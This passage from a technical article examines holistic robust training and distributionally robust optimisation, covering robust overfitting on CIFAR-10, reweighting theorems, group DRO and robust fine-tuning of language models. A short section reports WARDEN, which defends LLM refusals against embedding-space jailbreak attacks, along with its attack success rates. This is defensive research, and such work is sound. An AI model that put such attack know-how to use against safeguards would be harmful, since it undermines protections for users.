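Quadrupling the radius roughly doubles the reduction in variance and more than quadruples the increase in average loss. One can estimate both on held-out data for several radii and choose an acceptable trade-off. Choosing the radius with the lowest average held-out loss ignores the reduction in variance.

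Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many cases the model will handle. A steadier loss matters to someone who makes a few large investments. But over a million independent forecasts, the average loss has a standard deviation of only about 0.0002 with either method, which is less than the 0.0006 that DRO adds to the average at $r = 0.003$.

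## Does the argument hold for neural networks?

Holistic robust training is the most complete attempt to apply the large-deviation argument to neural networks. It reduces overfitting in adversarial training, where networks train on deliberately altered images, but stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right time gives a lower error. The method's guarantee does not cover the networks that its published algorithm trains. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, reweighting the data tends to have little effect.

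### Holistic robust training

Bennouna and colleagues wanted one training loss that covers sampling error, evasion and poisoning. In evasion, an attacker alters the inputs slightly when the model is in use. In poisoning, someone corrupts part of the training data, for example by changing labels.

Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of changes an attacker may make to an input, and let $\alpha$ be the largest fraction of the training data that someone may have corrupted. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ that one can reach from the empirical distribution $P_n$ in two steps:

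1. Move up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability anywhere, and change each remaining point by something in $\mathcal{N}$. Call the result $Q'$.
2. Choose any $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q'\|Q) \leq r$.

The second step uses the forward ball. The holistic robust loss of a model is its highest expected loss over the resulting set. Suppose the classifier in the running example makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 samples, and small changes to the inputs could make it misclassify another 150. These changes can raise its error from 10% to 25%. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a further 20 samples can become mistakes, which gives 27%. Allowing a relative entropy of up to $r = 0.003$ raises this to 30.5%.

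With $\alpha = r = 0$, the loss reduces to that of adversarial training, which alters each training input to maximize the loss and then fits the model to the altered inputs. With $\alpha = 0$ and no changes to the inputs, the loss reduces to the robust loss over the forward ball.

The certificate guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-rn+O(1)}$, the holistic robust loss is at least the expected loss on attacked test data for all parameter settings of the network at once. The first step of the proof requires the attacker's real changes to lie strictly inside $\mathcal{N}$ and the fraction of corrupted data to be strictly below $\alpha$. This slack serves the same purpose as $\delta$ in the enlarged ball described earlier, and the $O(1)$ term comes from the same covering prefactor. Bennouna and colleagues also prove a counterpart to the earlier optimality result. If a forecast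 is lower than the holistic robust loss for some model on some sample, the forecast fails the guarantee for some data distribution and attacker.

With $\alpha = 0$, the worst expected loss is the same whether one alters the inputs before or after applying relative entropy. An algorithm can therefore alter the inputs first and then look for the worst weights. Write $\ell_i^{\mathcal{N}}(\theta)$ for the loss on sample $i$ after the most harmful allowed change, and $\ell^{\max}(\theta)$ for the largest loss on any possible data point. The weights $q_0, \dots, q_n$ solve

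$$\max_{q \geq 0}\; q_0\,\ell^{\max}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i^{\mathcal{N}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=0}^n q_i = 1, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{1}{nq_i} \leq r.$$

The weight $q_0$ allows for outcomes that are missing from the sample.

In practice, the algorithm processes one minibatch (a small random part of the training data) at a time. It first alters each image by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss while keeping the total change within $\mathcal{N}$. It then solves for the weights within the batch, using the batch's highest loss in place of $\ell^{\max}$. Finally, it updates the network with a gradient step on the weighted loss, treating the weights as constants.

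Solving for the weights adds little time when the network is large. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, one pass over the training data took 2.75 minutes, compared with 2.60 for adversarial training and 0.24 for ERM.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image networks can usually train until they fit their data perfectly without a rise in test error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training is different. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images in which the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

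They called this robust overfitting and found it on other datasets too. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, further training raised the error under a weaker attack from 62.7% to 85.5%. Wider networks had lower errors, but their errors also rose late in training.

Bennouna and colleagues offer a partial explanation by splitting the gap between training and test loss into two parts. Let $D$ and $D'$ be independent samples of the same size, and let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be the models that adversarial training selects on them. Write $D'(\theta)$ for the sample $D'$ after the attacker has altered it to do the most damage to model $\theta$. The average gap is then

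$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{D'(\theta)}(\theta) - L_{D'(\theta')}(\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L_{D'(\theta')}(\theta) - L_{D'(\theta')}(\theta')\big].$$

The first term, the adversary shift, measures how much worse $\theta$ does when the attacker targets $\theta$ instead of $\theta'$, so it cannot be negative. The second term compares two models on the same altered sample. If $\theta'$ has the lowest loss of all models on $D'(\theta')$, this term is the ordinary overfitting gap of ERM on altered data, and it cannot be negative either.

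That condition requires a saddle point. If the attacker alters the data to hurt $\theta'$ and then makes no further changes, no other model can have a lower loss on the altered data. This holds for convex losses such as logistic regression, but it is not guaranteed in general for neural networks. A network could learn to recognise one fixed set of altered images and stay vulnerable to other changes. Bennouna and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Gidel and co-authors as evidence that the condition may hold approximately.

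The total gap is non-negative even without a saddle point, because adversarial training is ERM with a different loss function and the two-sample argument for ERM still applies. The decomposition also shows that the gap is at least as large as that of ERM on the altered data. This does not show that adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training on unaltered images, which would need a comparison with ERM on the original data. The result also concerns models that minimise the training loss exactly, so it does not explain why the test error starts to rise at a particular point in training.

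More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a lower bound on the gap without assuming a saddle point. They consider regression with squared loss, where $\sigma^2$ is the part of the loss that comes from noise in the labels. Suppose the model's output changes by at most $K$ times the change in the input, and the attacker can move each input by at most $\rho$. If the loss on the unaltered training data is $L_n$, the gap on attacked data is at least

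$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{L_n} + K\rho\big)^2.$$

A model's population loss cannot fall below the noise level, and the bracket limits how much the attacker can raise the training loss. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $L_n = 0.04$ and $K\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. With no attack, the same formula gives a lower bound of 0.21. The formula therefore proves that a model that has memorised noisy labels still has a gap under attack, but not that the attack widens the gap.

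Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, give an account that depends on the stage of training. They treat the random fluctuations of the network's parameters during training as a probability distribution and apply a PAC-Bayes bound to it. The bound includes a term that multiplies the spread of the parameters in each direction by the curvature of the loss in that direction. When the learning rate drops, the parameters fluctuate less and this term falls, which matches the brief improvement in test error. The curvature then keeps growing, and eventually the term rises again. This explanation fits the timing better than a static gap does, and it is consistent with a finding by Rice and colleagues that smoother learning-rate schedules still led to robust overfitting. But it relies on local approximations of the loss and on normally distributed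 parameters, so it is more evidence about a mechanism than a guarantee for a trained network.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Bennouna and colleagues repeated the robust overfitting experiment with ResNet-18, using $r > 0$ and $\alpha = 0$. The next table shows the error on attacked test images. The best error is the lowest at any point in training, so the test set itself picks the checkpoint. The figures for the other regularisation methods come from Rice and colleagues, who used the same type of network and the same attack. (The later paper appears to swap the best errors of the two parameter penalties.)

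| Training method | Error at the end | Best error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 46.8% |
| With a penalty on absolute parameter values | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| With a penalty on squared parameter values | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy and robustness | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Holistic robust training | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| With mixup, which blends pairs of images | 49.1% | 46.3% |
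| With cutout, which masks part of each image | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| With early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |

At the end of training, holistic robust training's error was 4.3 percentage points lower than adversarial training's and had risen only 1.8 points from its lowest value. With modest values of $r$, its test loss fell throughout training. But its lowest error was a point higher than adversarial training's, and cutout and mixup did about as well as holistic robust training at the end.

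Early stopping did better than all of them. Bennouna and colleagues object that the best moment to stop may be hard to find, because the error changes steeply around it, especially when data are scarce. But in this experiment, Rice and colleagues came within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint by setting aside 1,000 training images and stopping when the error on those images was lowest.

A second experiment isolates sampling error more directly. Bennouna and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on random subsets containing 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with $r$ equal to 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 and no attacks or corrupted labels. They repeated each setting ten times. Positive values of $r$ lowered the average test loss and made it vary less between subsets. The benefit was largest for the smallest subsets.

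This result is consistent with the idea that relative entropy protects against sampling error, but it concerns the cross-entropy loss. In the experiments with reported error rates, the differences between relative entropy alone and ERM were mostly small. The next table gives average test errors over ten trials. "Reduced data" means a random quarter of the training images, and "corrupted labels" means 10% of the training labels are wrong.

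| Setting | ERM | Relative entropy only | Adversarial training | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no corruption | 9.4% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| All data, attacked test images | 35.4% | 38.1% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| Reduced data, corrupted labels | 28.8% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 25.3% |
| Reduced data, attacked test images | 43.9% | 43.9% | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| Reduced data, corrupted labels, attacked test images | 52.2% | 49.9% | 40.6% | 36.6% |

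The table has no row for reduced data alone, which would be the cleanest test of whether $r$ lowers the error rate.

The researchers chose each method's settings on validation data, and zero was among the candidate values of $r$. In the fourth row, ERM and relative entropy have the same average error and the same worst error over the ten trials (50.5%). The researchers most likely selected $r = 0$, which turns the relative-entropy method into ERM. In the third row, the holistic method has the same average and worst errors as a version that uses only $\alpha$. They probably selected $r = 0$ here too, which removes relative entropy, even though the networks had only a quarter of the data.

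Holistic training has or ties for the lowest error in every row of the table, partly because it includes the other methods there as special cases. With reliable validation data, such a method should rarely do much worse than any of its special cases. The researchers also tried 64 combinations of its three parameters, compared with four settings each for relative entropy alone and adversarial training. The comparison is therefore good evidence that holistic training is useful, but weak evidence for the large-deviation argument behind one of its parameters.

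### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

The certificate requires the exact worst case, but the algorithm replaces it with three approximations. All three tend to make the computed loss too low, which is the kind of error that causes disappointment.

PGD may miss the most harmful change to an image, so the algorithm can underestimate the image's worst-case loss. The algorithm also computes weights separately for each minibatch. Because the robust loss is a concave function of the empirical distribution, its average over equally sized batches is never higher than its value on the full sample.

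The third approximation matters most because the highest loss in a batch can be far below the highest loss on any possible data point. Suppose a classifier makes one mistake in 1,000 training samples and $r = 0.1$. With 0-1 loss, its robust loss over the full sample is 10.0%. If we split the sample into ten batches of 100 and keep the true maximum loss of 1, the batches' robust losses average 9.8%. If we instead use each batch's own highest loss, nine batches have a robust loss of zero and the tenth has 12.8%, for an average of 1.3%. A true error of 9%, like that of the networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, would exceed the 1.3% forecast but not the other two.

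The batch approximation therefore removes most of the forward ball's protection against mistakes that did not occur in the sample, and the guarantee depends on that protection. Using the true maximum instead would make the method untrainable, because cross-entropy can be so high on some possible input that the robust loss stays large however well the network fits its data.

Even without these approximations, the theorem would not cover the experiments on robust overfitting and data subsets. Both use $\alpha = 0$, which leaves no slack for the first step of the ambiguity set.

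The values of $r$ are not calibrated to sampling error either. For a subset of 2,500 images, Chernoff's radius for a fixed classifier at 95% confidence is 0.0012, and the smallest positive $r$ in the experiment is about 40 times that. A guarantee for all networks at once would require a far larger radius than any the researchers tried. Choosing $r$ by validation also violates the guarantee's assumption, described earlier, that the radius is fixed in advance.

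Bennouna and colleagues report that the certificate nevertheless holds in practice. In the setting with all three problems, their method's training loss was an upper limit on the test loss with high probability, while the other methods' training losses were not. But ten trials give little information about a rare event. Even if the test loss never exceeded the training loss in those trials, the 95% upper limit on the probability of it doing so would be 26%.

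The setting also raises the training loss, because one training label in ten is wrong and a network that has learned the right labels has a high loss on those images. The test labels are correct, so a training loss above the test loss may have little to do with $r$.

A direct test would be to train networks on many independent, uncorrupted subsets and count how often the test loss exceeds the robust training loss. The radius $r$ would have to be small enough for some of these failures to occur. With 2,500 images and $r = 0.05$, the exponential factor $e^{-rn}$ is about $5 \times 10^{-55}$, so no experiment could measure the failure rate. With $r = 0.001$, the factor is about 8%.

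### Reweighting a network that fits its data

If a network has zero loss on every training sample, it also has zero loss under every reweighting of those samples. ERM and minimising the worst-case loss over reweightings then have the same solutions, and the training procedure determines which solution the network reaches.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that in some cases the two methods reach the same model. Take a linear model with more parameters than samples, trained by gradient descent on squared loss. With weights $q_i$, which may change at every step, the update is

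$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,(\theta_t\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each update adds a combination of the training inputs $x_i$. If these inputs are linearly independent, only one model that can be reached in this way fits all the labels. So if the training loss goes to zero, the model converges to that one, whatever the weights.

For example, let the inputs be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, with labels 2 and 3. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at $\theta = (2,3,0)$. Giving the second sample more weight makes the second parameter reach 3 sooner, but gradient descent still ends at the same $\theta$.

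Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks that train for long enough, provided the weights on the training examples converge to positive values. The outputs of the reweighted network then approach those of the ERM network as the width grows. With a small penalty on the parameters, if the final training loss is below $\epsilon$, the outputs of a very wide network still differ from those of the ERM network by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A penalty can change the outputs substantially only if it is strong enough to keep the network from fitting its training data.

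For classification with logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but their direction converges to the same maximum-margin classifier under any example weights that stay away from zero. There is no such result for wide networks trained without a penalty. Real networks are also narrower than the theory assumes, and people often stop training earlier.

These theorems may help reconcile the two kinds of result on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier's labels depend on the direction of its parameters, and its confidence depends on their size. Weights can therefore change the test loss at a given point in training without changing the error rate much. This is only an analogy for ResNet-18.

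The theorems do not cover the exact holistic robust loss, because $\ell^{\max}$ can come from a point outside the sample. With the batch approximation, the method again reweights the training samples. The theory also does not cover adversarial training, because the attacker changes the inputs at every step. Such training typically leaves some training loss, so reweighting can still have an effect.

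*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows that how well group DRO works depends heavily on whether the network fits its training data. Group DRO minimises the highest average loss among several predefined groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The other tasks were recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI). The table gives test accuracy on the group where each network did worst.

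| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After full training, ERM and group DRO both had at least 99% training accuracy on every group, and group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. With early stopping, neither method could fit all the training data. ERM then did badly on rare groups, while group DRO fit them but lost one to three points of average accuracy. Strong penalties on the parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks.

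Sagawa and colleagues designed these experiments to measure distribution shift, since a user may meet a different mix of groups. But the failure after full training also involves sampling error. The fully trained networks classified nearly every training image in the rare groups correctly and still misclassified many new images from the same groups. An ambiguity set that contains only mixtures of the training groups does not protect against this error. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of a group with $n_g$ samples, where the user chooses $C$. Like Hoeffding's margin, this term is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a group of 56 images gets ten times the margin of a group of 5,600.

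### Tests on language models

Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, so some training loss remains and reweighting can have a larger effect. The closest counterpart to holistic robust training is WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. It trains a model to refuse harmful requests while an attacker alters the numerical vectors that represent the words in each request. It then uses the reverse ball to give more weight to the requests with the highest losses.

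The researchers added WARDEN to three existing training methods and tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests, using several types of attack. The gains were largest where the original method had left the model vulnerable. On Mistral-7B, one method allowed 44% of attacks to succeed on average, and WARDEN lowered this to 21%. There was little room for improvement where few attacks had succeeded before, which matches the pattern in image networks, where weights matter only if some losses remain high.

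One version reduced successful attacks on Llama-3-8B to zero, but the model's score on a test of harmless requests fell to 65%. The attacks were also tested on only 40 requests, so the success rate of a single type of attack can have a standard error of up to 8 percentage points.

WARDEN and the algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* both compute their weights within minibatches. The concavity argument also applies to the reverse ball, so the average of the batch losses is again no higher than the robust loss of the full dataset.

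Sahu and Wells fit the model's relative preference between two answers to the difference between the answers' reward scores, and make this fit robust to changes in the data. In tests on emotional texts, several competing objectives, and dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, their method did better than earlier methods on mixtures of preferences absent from the training data.

When some labels are wrong, Dr. DPO shifts weight in the opposite direction from holistic robust training. With $\alpha > 0$, the holistic method takes weight from the samples with the lowest losses, so mislabelled samples with high losses keep theirs. Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs of answers that the model is more likely to rank correctly. At a temperature of 1, the formula in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives a pair with a 90% probability of being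 ranked correctly nine times the weight of a pair with a 10% probability.

The table separates the experiments by what changes between training and testing.

| Experiment | Difference between training and test data | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bennouna and colleagues, subsets of CIFAR-10 | New images from the same source | Sampling error |
| Bennouna and colleagues, robust overfitting | New images, same attack | Sampling error under attack |
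| Sagawa and colleagues | Performance on the worst group | Distribution shift, with sampling error in small groups |
| WARDEN | New requests and other types of attack | Robustness to attack |
| KLDPO, from Xu and colleagues | Different preferences | Distribution shift |
| Sahu and Wells | Unseen mixtures of preferences | Distribution shift |

A better score after preferences or attacks change is useful, but it does not test whether the robust training loss reliably predicts the loss on new data from the same source.
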